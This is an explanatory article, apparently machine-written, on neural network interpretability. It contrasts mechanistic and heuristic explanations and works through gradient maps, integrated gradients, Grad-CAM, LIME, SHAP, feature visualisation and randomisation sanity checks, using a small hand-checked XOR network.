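# Mechanistic and heuristic explanations of neural networks, and why they avoid claims about what models represent

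## Two ways to explain a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. A training procedure changes these numbers a little at a time until the function does well at a task, such as labelling photographs or continuing a piece of text. Because nobody chooses the numbers by hand, the people who train a network can read every one of them and still not know how it does its job. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat it as the oddity of the whole field that researchers can measure a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number, yet have to study it much as naturalists study a system they did not design.

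Interpretability research tries to explain what neural networks do and why. Its explanations fall roughly into two kinds. Some show what a network's output depends on, often as a picture, such as a photograph with the influential pixels highlighted. Others take the network apart and follow the computation from input to output. Both kinds raise the question, as much philosophical as technical, of whether the numbers inside a network represent anything, and whether an explanation has to take a position on that. Researchers who introduce new methods of explanation often decline to take one.

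### Weights, layers, activations, gradients

The basic part of a network is the unit. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. It then passes the total through a fixed non-linear function (one whose graph is not a straight line). The simplest such function, and perhaps the most common, is ReLU (rectified linear unit). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The function's output is the unit's activation.

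The lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* contain a worked case. The weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the bias is 0.5, and the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The weighted sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09, and the bias brings it to 0.87. With ReLU the activation would be 0.87 too. (The slides use a different function, the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and get 0.70.)

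Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes in the list of numbers that the previous layer produced. In the notation of *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a textbook section, a network with n layers computes f(x) = fn(…f2(f1(x))), where x is the input and n is the depth. The last layer gives the output, and the others are hidden layers. "Activation" can mean one unit's number or a layer's whole list. Unlike weights and biases, which are fixed after training, activations vary with the input.

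A gradient measures how sensitive an output is to each of its inputs. If raising one input by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.03, the slope of the output with respect to that input is about −3. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each input. Training uses the slopes of the error with respect to the weights. The computer works out which way to nudge each weight to reduce the error, nudges them all, and repeats. Many explanation methods instead use slopes with respect to the input, to find which pixels or words would change the output most.

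### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and let the network compute

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

There is one hidden layer with two units, h1 and h2. All the weights into it are 1, the biases are 0 and −1, and the output y uses the weights 1 and −2. The example comes from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), and Cinar and Gaussier (2017) reproduce it in their own lecture slides. It has only four possible inputs:

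| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR.

Without the ReLUs, the network couldn't compute XOR, because it would reduce to a formula of the form y = a·x1 + b·x2 + c. For any such formula, the outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1). For XOR, the first pair must add up to 0 and the second to 2, so no choice of a, b and c works.

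When both inputs are 1, raising x1 to 1.1 changes h1 to 2.1 and h2 to 1.1, so y becomes 2.1 − 2.2 = −0.1. The slope is therefore −1 for x1 and, by symmetry, for x2. The input (1, 0) is at the corner where h2 starts to rise, so y falls whether x1 increases or decreases, and the gradient is undefined there. Software usually treats the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0, so it reports a slope of 1 for x1.

### The two kinds defined

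A heuristic explanation shows what an output or internal unit responds to, usually as a picture, without tracing the steps between input and output. For the small network with both inputs on, it would show that y depends equally on x1 and x2 and drops if either rises.

A mechanistic explanation describes what parts inside the network do and how together they produce the behaviour. For the same network, the explanation is that h1 equals the number of inputs that are on, and h2 is above zero only when both are on. The output is h1 minus twice h2, so the subtraction cancels h1 when both inputs are on and leaves it unchanged when only one is.

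The difference matters when someone wants to know about more than one case. The formula y = 2 − x1 − x2 has the same output and slopes at (1, 1) as the small network, so the heuristic account above fits both. But with both inputs off, the formula gives 2 and the network gives 0. The mechanistic account distinguishes them, and it also supports predictions about interventions. If h2 is held at 0 while the network runs, the output at (1, 1) should be 2. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that philosophers of science value mechanistic explanations partly because they support such predictions. Neither account includes the claim that h2 *represents* the fact that both inputs are on, which would need further argument.

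### What other authors call them

This pair of labels is not standard. Many authors say "attribution", "saliency" or "post hoc" where "heuristic" stands here. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for instance, sort explanations three ways: models that are readable by design, such as small decision trees; post hoc methods, which take a finished model and produce an account that correlates with its behaviour; and mechanistic interpretability. They warn that the post hoc kind can amount to just-so stories that happen to fit on some inputs. "Heuristic", as defined above, carries no such verdict, since a picture of what an output depends on may be perfectly accurate. (Mathematicians also use "heuristic" for a non-rigorous argument that supports a conclusion without proving it, which is a different use of the word.)

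"Mechanistic" has had a more tangled career. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four senses of "mechanistic interpretability" in circulation:

- a narrow technical sense, for research that explains networks through their causal mechanisms;
- a broad technical sense, for any research that describes a model's internals;
- a narrow cultural sense, for any research that comes from the community which grew up around the term;
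- a broad cultural sense, for any interpretability research on AI, and on language models especially.

The narrow cultural sense of "mechanistic" depends on who wrote a paper, not on its content. Researchers in natural language processing were running causal tests on the internals of language models before that community arrived, and much of their work fits the technical senses but isn't usually called mechanistic.

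Chris Olah, who started the interpretability team at the AI company OpenAI, brought the term into public use in 2020 in a series of articles on "circuits", groups of connected units that carry out a recognisable job. At the time, the dominant way to explain an image classifier was the saliency map, or heat map, which scores each pixel by how much it mattered to the output. Many of Olah's colleagues at Google Brain, the research group where he had worked before, deeply distrusted these maps. In remarks that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected, Olah recalls that saliency maps had put one senior colleague off the whole field, and that this colleague told him "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would distinguish his kind of work from saliency maps and persuade such sceptics to give it another look.

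The name did not keep its narrow meaning for long. The researchers around Olah moved from images to language models, others joined them, and by 2022 Neel Nanda, a prominent member of the community, was describing mechanistic work in a popular guide by its culture and research taste instead of by a strict definition. He counted activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one that the same part had on another input, as mechanistic. He did not count the paper he credited with the technique, although that paper had used it to edit a language model. Researchers have since begun to use gradient-based attribution, which Olah had coined the term to exclude, in mechanistic work too.

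Some researchers define "mechanistic" more narrowly. The strictest definition that Saphra and Wiegreffe report counts an explanation as mechanistic only if it gives a complete causal pathway from input to output. That would exclude some of the field's best-known results, such as the account of induction heads. These are parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", they look back to what followed an earlier "A", which helps the model predict "B". The account covers only part of the pathway, leaving out how the model detects that the text repeats in twos and how it gets from looking at the earlier "B" to producing a new one. Few researchers have adopted this standard, and it seems too strict to be useful as a definition because it doesn't distinguish an account of half the mechanism from no account at all. The definition of mechanistic explanation given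 earlier is closest to the narrow technical sense, and an account can meet it for part of a behaviour.

In their long survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. They add that the field's scope and standards are still evolving.

### Cases on the border

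Feature visualisation on its own is a heuristic explanation, although it counts as mechanistic in the broad technical sense. It produces a synthetic image that makes a chosen unit, possibly deep inside the network, respond as strongly as possible, but it doesn't trace the computation. For h2 in the small network, the equivalent would be the input (1, 1), which gives h2 its highest value. That input alone doesn't reveal the bias of −1 that keeps h2 inactive when only one input is 1, or the weight of −2 through which h2 lowers the output. The two kinds of explanation are also related historically. According to Barez and colleagues, the circuits programme of 2020 developed out of a series of feature visualisation studies from 2017.

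Whether an explanation is heuristic depends on what it tells the reader, not on which parts of the network the method uses. To compute the gradient for a heat map, software works back through every layer and uses the weights along the way. But the finished map contains only one score per pixel and mentions no internal parts, so it is a heuristic explanation.

The awkward case on the other side is a complete log, which records every multiplication, addition and ReLU the network performs on one input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives output y for input x. For the small network at (1, 1), the log is short: 1 + 1 = 2, ReLU(2) = 2; 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, ReLU(1) = 1; 2 − 2·1 = 0. For a network with billions of weights, it would run to billions of lines, and a person who read them all would have verified the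 output without learning why the network produced it. Even the short log covers only one input. It records that h1 is 2, but not that h1 is always the number of inputs that are on.

It is hard to define mechanistic explanation in a way that excludes the log. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require such an explanation to concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, be open to refutation, and give causes step by step. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), restates the last condition as a requirement for a continuous causal chain, as opposed to a correlation or a general law. For example, saying that a heated metal rod expands because its atoms vibrate harder and move apart gives such a chain, while citing the law that metals expand when heated does not. The log seems to meet all four conditions, since it concerns the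 network, every number in it is real, anybody can check it, and it has no gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't deny that it is an explanation, but they object that it is typically not a good one because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

The contrast between heuristic and mechanistic explanations mixes the question of what an explanation refers to with the question of whether anyone can understand it. A heat map refers only to inputs and an output, and is easy to understand. The full log refers to every step, but is useless to a human reader. The description of h1 as a count and h2 as a correction refers to internal steps and is also understandable, which is usually what people hope for when they ask for a mechanism.

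Whether an explanation cites the right things is mostly a matter of fact about the network, but whether it is understandable depends on the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression: someone understands a set of observations if they have a shorter account from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. Shortness alone isn't enough, as they acknowledge, because a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't help anyone understand it. A person must also be able to use the compressed account, and how much detail they need depends on their purpose. Someone who has to guarantee how a safety-critical system will behave needs an account much closer to the log than someone who only wants to steer it.

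Some networks may also have no usable explanation, because they rely on concepts that people cannot grasp however well anyone explains them. A trace of such a network's steps would be as opaque as the log. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak assumption that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour. They state this as a conjecture, offer no argument that it is true, and invite others to prove or refute it.

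## How heat maps and synthetic images are made

An image classifier computes a score for each of its labels, such as "tiger cat" or "fireboat". A final function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A heat map explains one label's score or probability by showing which pixels mattered to it, and the main methods use different definitions of "mattered".

### Plain gradient maps

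If a score were simply a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with this easy case and extended it to deep networks. A deep network's score S is not a weighted sum, but for images very close to a given image I₀ it behaves almost like one:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀

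To make the map, software runs the network on the image, then works back from the chosen score to calculate a slope for each pixel, or three slopes for a colour pixel (red, green and blue). It drops the minus signs, keeps the largest of the three, and displays the result as brightness. A small change to a bright pixel would alter the score a lot. The method needs only one backward pass, so it is very fast.

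Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to lie on the object. They tested this by using the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a contest on labelled photographs. With five guesses per image, their system failed on 46.4% of the test images. The winner failed on 29.9%, but it was trained on the positions of objects, whereas their network was trained only on labels. The result is fair evidence that bright pixels tend to fall on the object, but it doesn't test the maps alone, because a separate algorithm used colour to extend each map over the rest of the object. Simonyan and colleagues added this step because a map may capture only the object's most distinctive part.

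Both slopes of the small XOR network are −1 at (1, 1), so the map would show two equally bright pixels. Because the map drops the signs, a viewer couldn't tell that raising either input lowers the output.

### Integrated gradients

A slope describes only how the output changes near a given input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so a gradient map attributes none of the output to x, even though x is the only input.

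Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline, which is a second input that stands for the absence of anything to see. For photographs they used a black image. The method moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps, measures the slopes at each step and averages them. It then multiplies each average by the distance that the input in question has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

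Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline and F is the network's output. The number α runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all input), so the integral is the average slope along the straight line from x′ to x. In the example, with 0 as the baseline, the slope is 1 for the first half of the way to x = 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, so x now gets full credit.

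The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the input and for the baseline. This property is called completeness. It holds because the change in output over each small step along the line is the sum of each input's slope times its step, and adding these changes from the baseline to the input gives the full difference. A computer can take only a finite number of steps, so the sum it gets is approximate. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, and they advised developers to check the sum and add steps if it was off.

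For the small network, take (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the input. Both inputs rise together along the line:

| Point on the line | h1 | h2 | y | Slope for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | changes here |
| (0.75, 0.75) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and −1 for the second. The two halves cancel, so integrated gradients gives each input a score of 0. Completeness requires only that the scores add up to 0, because the output is 0 at both ends of the line, and scores of 5 and −5 would also meet that requirement. But integrated gradients gives equal scores to inputs that play the same role in the network and have the same values, as these two do, so both scores must be 0.

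At the same point, the plain gradient gives −1 to each input and integrated gradients gives 0. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures how the output would change if an input increased slightly. Integrated gradients takes the difference in output between both inputs being on and both being off, which is 0 here, and divides it between the inputs. Each input still matters despite its score of 0, because switching off either one changes the output from 0 to 1. The scores also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), only x2 changes, so x1 gets 0 and x2 gets −1.

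Neither set of scores mentions h1 or h2. In the case of integrated gradients, this follows from a deliberate requirement, which Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance: if two networks give the same output for every input, they must get the same scores, however differently they work inside. Consider a second network:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The second network gives the same output as the small network for all inputs between 0 and 1, but computes it differently. One hidden unit measures how far the sum of the inputs falls short of 1, the other measures how far it exceeds 1, and the output is 1 minus both. The gradient at (1, 1) and the integrated gradients are the same for both networks, so neither method can distinguish the two mechanisms.

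Sundararajan and colleagues relied on such requirements, called axioms, because they could find no experiment that separated a misbehaving method from a misbehaving network. They argued that a method built on axioms at least rules out errors caused by the method itself. They also offered a proof that, among methods that add up slopes along a path, only integrated gradients always treats symmetrical inputs equally. Later papers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims as first stated, according to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. That paper gives four other sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a stated class of methods. All of this work assumes that the baseline has already been chosen.

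The 2017 paper also showed that the method can help find faults. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, the scores showed that the word "charles" pushed the network towards "yes/no". In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, several atoms got identical scores although they had different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design. However, they acknowledged in their conclusion that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic that a network uses. XOR depends entirely on an interaction, since the effect of each input reverses when the other one is on, and two scores of zero do not show this.

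### Grad-CAM

Some of the early pixel-level maps had a different problem: for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" looked nearly the same as the map for "dog". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted maps that would differ between labels. Their method is for convolutional networks, in which a hidden layer applies the same set of detectors at every position in the image. The activations of one detector form a grid, or channel. Grad-CAM usually works on the last convolutional layer, in three steps:

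1. For each channel k, compute the slope of the label's score with respect to every activation in the grid, and average these slopes into one weight, wₖ.
2. At each position, multiply each channel's activation by its weight and add up the results.
3. Replace negative totals with 0.

The heat at position p is ReLU(Σₖ wₖ·Aₖ(p)), where wₖ is the weight of channel k and Aₖ(p) is its activation at that position. Suppose two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.25. Where their activations are 4 and 2, the heat is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the activations are instead 0 and 4, the sum is −1, which ReLU sets to 0.

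Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative totals to keep only the evidence for a label. They reported that without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the labelled object and located it less well. As a result, a viewer can't tell a position that counted against the label from one that made no difference.

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" reports that, on the same network, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps were wrong for 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from plain gradient maps. It also claims that Grad-CAM maps were more faithful to the network than earlier ones, exposed biases in training data, and helped untrained people pick the better of two networks even when both made the same predictions. The paper acknowledges that the maps are coarse. In two common networks, the grid has only 14 × 14 positions,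 which software stretches over the whole photograph. Such a map can pick out the cat but doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat". Multiplying the map by a sharper pixel-level one brought out the stripes and pointed ears.

Unlike integrated gradients, Grad-CAM uses activations from inside the network, so two networks with identical outputs may get different maps. Because Grad-CAM adds all the channels together, the finished map shows where in the image the evidence was, but not which channels responded or what later layers did with their activations.

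### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP need only a network's inputs and outputs, so they also work on models that have no gradient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, describes both. LIME makes many copies of an input with some parts removed, runs the network on each copy, and fits a simple formula, typically a weighted sum, to the outputs. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. Each part's weight in the formula is its score.

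On the small network, the result depends on how much more the copies closer to the original count. The copies of (1, 1) are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If all four count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum gives both inputs a weight of 0, as integrated gradients does. If (0, 0) is ignored because it is too unlike the original, the best fit is y = 2 − x1 − x2, the formula that matched the small network at (1, 1) but failed with both inputs off. Its weights are −1 and −1, the same as the gradient.

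SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It starts from a baseline, adds the parts of the input one at a time, and records how much the output changes with each addition. A part's score is the average change it causes over all possible orders. In the small network, x1 and x2 each raise the output by 1 if added first and lower it by 1 if added second, so both get a score of 0.

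SHAP and integrated gradients can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the function min(x1, x2), which returns the smaller of its inputs, with (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 3) as the input. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is smaller than x2 all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley rule gives each input half the credit, because neither raises the output without the other. The researchers called preferring one answer to the other "somewhat subjective".

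Exact SHAP scores take a lot of computation. Twenty parts have more than a million possible combinations, so software usually has to estimate the scores from a sample. It also has to assign an output to an input with parts missing. It can fill the gaps with baseline values, or average over the values that are likely given the remaining parts. Sarpong and Commey explain that the two approaches agree in general only if the parts are statistically independent, which they rarely are in real data. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, class LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM as methods that don't explain the mechanism.

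### What a heat map should now report

Sarpong and Commey mainly argue that every method of this kind rests on assumptions, and that scores mean little unless the researcher states those assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use such scores, as a suggestion rather than an agreed standard. The three items that matter most to someone looking at a heat map are the target, the baseline and the path.

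The target is the number that the map explains. Simonyan and colleagues and Selvaraju and colleagues used the label's score before the softmax, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues defined their method for outputs between 0 and 1, such as probabilities. The choice of target can change the map. A pixel that lowers the "dog" score without changing the "cat" score makes "cat" more probable, so it would be dark in a map of the "cat" score but bright in a map of the "cat" probability.

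The baseline fixes the comparison. *Spectral Integrated Gradients*, as its short title runs, gives an idea of how much this can matter.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test of integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs with three different baselines. The quality score was 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with an average-colour image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The test covers one network, and the researchers were promoting a rival method whose score varied much less. Even so, the choice of baseline nearly doubled the score here, and a paper that reports only "integrated gradients" leaves that choice out.

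No baseline is right for every purpose. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as an advantage, because it makes clear which question the map is used to answer. But the average state of a physical system, a common default baseline, may be a state the system never reaches.

The path raises a similar difficulty, because a straight line between two realistic states may still pass through states with no physical meaning, and the slopes there count as much as any others. Researchers can choose a different path, such as one that gradually sharpens a blurred photograph. With the same endpoints, the total stays the same, but how it is divided among the inputs can change. Researchers therefore need to report both the path and the number of steps along it.

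*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from EEG recordings, reports most of these details. The researchers used two baselines, one all zeros and one of random noise with the same mean and variance as the training data. They took 100 steps along the path and explained 4,000 samples, all cases of depression that the network had correctly identified. The scores therefore don't cover the network's mistakes. Because the researchers dropped the minus signs before averaging, the scores also can't show whether an electrode's signal counted for or against a diagnosis.

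Sarpong and Commey add that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the network only if the same choices went into both. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports that maps can look alike even when the backward calculations that produced them differ, so agreement can mislead too. Such errors can carry over into mechanistic work that uses attribution.

### Synthetic images

Unlike a heat map, which needs an existing image, feature visualisation creates a new one. The software usually starts from random noise and computes the slope of a chosen unit's activation with respect to every pixel. It then changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats these two steps many times. The method resembles training, except that it adjusts the image instead of the weights.

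Simonyan and colleagues used an early version to make pictures of whole classes. They looked for the image I that maximised

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S is the label's score, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how heavily large values count against the image. They started from an all-zero image instead of noise. They targeted the score because software can raise a label's probability merely by making the other labels less likely. They also tried the probability, and took the fact that the results "were not visually prominent" as support for their choice.

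The unit h2 in the small network shows why the procedure needs a constraint such as the λ term. Once x1 + x2 is above 1, h2 equals x1 + x2 − 1, so raising the inputs always raises h2 and the climb never ends. (If both inputs start at 0, the slope of h2 is 0 and the inputs don't change.) Subtracting λ(x1² + x2²) makes the climb stop where both inputs equal 1/(2λ), which is (2, 2) if λ is 0.25 and (5, 5) if λ is 0.1. The brightness of the picture therefore depends on the researcher's choice of λ.

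The evenness of the picture also comes from the constraint. h2 responds only to the sum of its inputs, so (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) all give it the same activation of 3. The constraint favours (2, 2) because it has the smallest sum of squares. A viewer might wrongly conclude that h2 responds best to two equal inputs.

With real photographs, an unconstrained climb tends to end in fine, noisy patterns that excite the unit but are unrecognisable. Researchers therefore add constraints to keep the image natural, such as penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or shifting and rotating the image slightly at every step so that only patterns that withstand these changes remain. Each constraint excludes some images that would have excited the unit just as much. If a unit responds to fine texture, for example, penalising sharp differences will tend to hide this. So the finished image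 depends on both what excites the unit and what the researcher thinks an image should look like.

Simonyan and colleagues presented their pictures as representative of a class according to the network's scoring, and noted that one picture could combine several aspects of a class's appearance. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) applied the idea to hidden units, pairing each activation with a synthetic image of what activates the unit. Its examples come from GoogLeNet, an image classifier chosen because its units seemed unusually meaningful, so the examples may not be typical. Even there, verbal labels lost information, because several units responded to floppy ears but differed slightly in the droop, length and surroundings they responded to. The article also acknowledges that such images don't show how a network combines the pieces to reach a decision.

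## Do the pictures show what the network did?

An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the network computes, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Suppose a network recognises boats mainly by the water around them. A heat map that highlights the hull would be plausible but unfaithful. One that highlights the water would be faithful, even though it would look like a malfunction.

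Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that a striking picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful to the network. Heat maps are particularly prone to this because gradient-based methods tend to emphasise edges. Edges also catch the human eye, so a map can look sensible for reasons unrelated to the network.

For most trained networks, nobody knows the correct map, so researchers can't check a map against it. Comparing methods with each other doesn't show which map is correct either. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some disagreement is expected because the methods define "mattered" differently. Researchers have therefore tested maps indirectly, by changing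 the network to see whether the map changes, changing the input to see whether the output responds as the map suggests, or constructing a task whose answer they already know.

### Randomising the network

A network's weights and biases hold what it has learned. If a heat map explains what the network learned, replacing those numbers with random ones should change the map substantially. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this test on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They started at the output and randomised one block of layers after another, in 17 stages, until nothing learned was left. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest unchanged, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and clothing.

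In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the smaller networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorising the labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. Its maps should therefore look different from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided Backprop failed. It works like the plain gradient, except that it sets negative slopes to 0 at every ReLU on the way back through the network. Its maps are cleaner, but they stayed the same however much of the network was random. With shuffled labels, the maps changed somewhat but still covered most of the digit and would have looked reasonable to a viewer. Guided Grad-CAM, the sharpened version of Grad-CAM that brought out the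 cat's stripes and ears, also failed, because it multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map.

The small XOR network shows how Guided Backprop scores can fail to reflect the weights. At (1, 1), the slope of y is 1 with respect to h1 and −2 with respect to h2. Guided Backprop replaces the −2 with 0, so it counts only the route through h1 and gives each input a score of 1. The true slope of y with respect to each input is −1. If the weight of −2 were −100, the true slope would be −99, but the scores would still be 1.

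Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector on the same photographs. An edge detector marks sharp transitions in an image without using a neural network, yet its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the heat maps, especially those from Guided Backprop.

The result for integrated gradients was mixed. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. The outline survives because the method multiplies each average slope by the distance between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, that distance is the pixel's own brightness, so the photograph shows through even if the slopes are random. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and with signs included, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the researchers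 had randomised the top layers. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review, counts only two of the tested methods as having fully passed, and notes that for some methods the numerical measures and the visual impression disagreed.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests with eight methods. On images, every method that left the gradients unmodified during backpropagation produced different pictures when the weights were randomised. This supports the view that Guided Backprop's problem is that it discards negative gradients. Researchers have since applied the idea of randomisation tests to sparse autoencoders, a tool of mechanistic explanation.

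### Objections to the randomisation tests

In a typical digit image, there is nothing to highlight except the digit. A saliency method may therefore highlight the digit for both a trained network and a random one, and the map for the trained network could still be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that Guided Backprop may have failed sanity checks because of such tasks, and designed other tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image.

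In one task, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, the images contained digits and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, both with 99% accuracy. In the third task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. The network reached about 77% accuracy. On all three tasks, the Guided Backprop maps for trained networks looked clearly different from those for random ones. In the espresso example, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for two comparison networks, one random and one not trained on the task, covered both photographs.

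These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Guided Backprop ignores only some of a network's weights. In the XOR network, for example, tripling the weight of h1 would triple both scores. On some tasks, the weights it does use are enough to produce a correct map. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method must be sensitive to the network it explains, but they conclude that this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. A user cannot tell from the map of an ordinary photograph whether the network or the photograph produced it.

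Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, objected to the way of comparing maps. One common measure is the structural similarity index, which compares two images patch by patch. It contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance (how far they vary together), and C is a constant. If the maps are unrelated, σ_AB is 0, and the factor is close to 0 as long as C is small compared with the variances. A method that produced fresh random static for every network would therefore pass the test with an excellent score and explain nothing. Gradients in ReLU networks do look statistically like noise, so part of the plain gradient's success may come from this.

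Binder and colleagues' second objection is to randomising from the top down. If the lower layers don't respond to a stretch of plain lake surface, no upper layers, random or trained, can make the output depend on it. A faithful map should therefore be dark there both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Some networks also contain skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, which has them, the scores for the 1,000 labels before and after randomising a single layer were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should stay similar too.

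This argument is weaker at the final stage of the cascade, when every weight is random and the Guided Backprop maps still looked the same. But Binder and colleagues also got the opposite result from a different test, in which they replaced patches of photographs with blurred copies and measured how well each map matched the effect on the network's output. Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. This test also has a weakness, because it measures the network's response to altered images unlike its training images.

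As Adebayo and colleagues recommended, a researcher can use randomisation to rule out a method for a particular purpose. If a method's maps look the same for a trained network and a random one, they can't help anyone debug the trained one. But ranking methods by how much their maps change does not rank them by faithfulness.

### What integrated gradients and SHAP cannot reveal

Even when a map depends on the network, people may draw the wrong conclusions from it. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would improve the chance of approval, and a radiologist whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Both questions are about how the output would change if an input changed by a limited amount. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that people can't reliably answer such questions with some of the most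 widely used methods.

Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete (the scores add up to the difference from the baseline output) and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if the network simply adds up separate functions of each input, the score of each input depends only on its own function. The theorem also needs two assumptions about the situation:

- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. A black image usually does.
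- As far as the user knows, the network could be any of a wide family of functions, including those made of straight pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this, because they compute functions of exactly that kind.

Under these conditions, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Suppose a rule predicts that the output will fall at least 80% of the time for every network whose output does fall. Then there is also a network whose output rises, but for which the rule predicts a fall at least 80% of the time.

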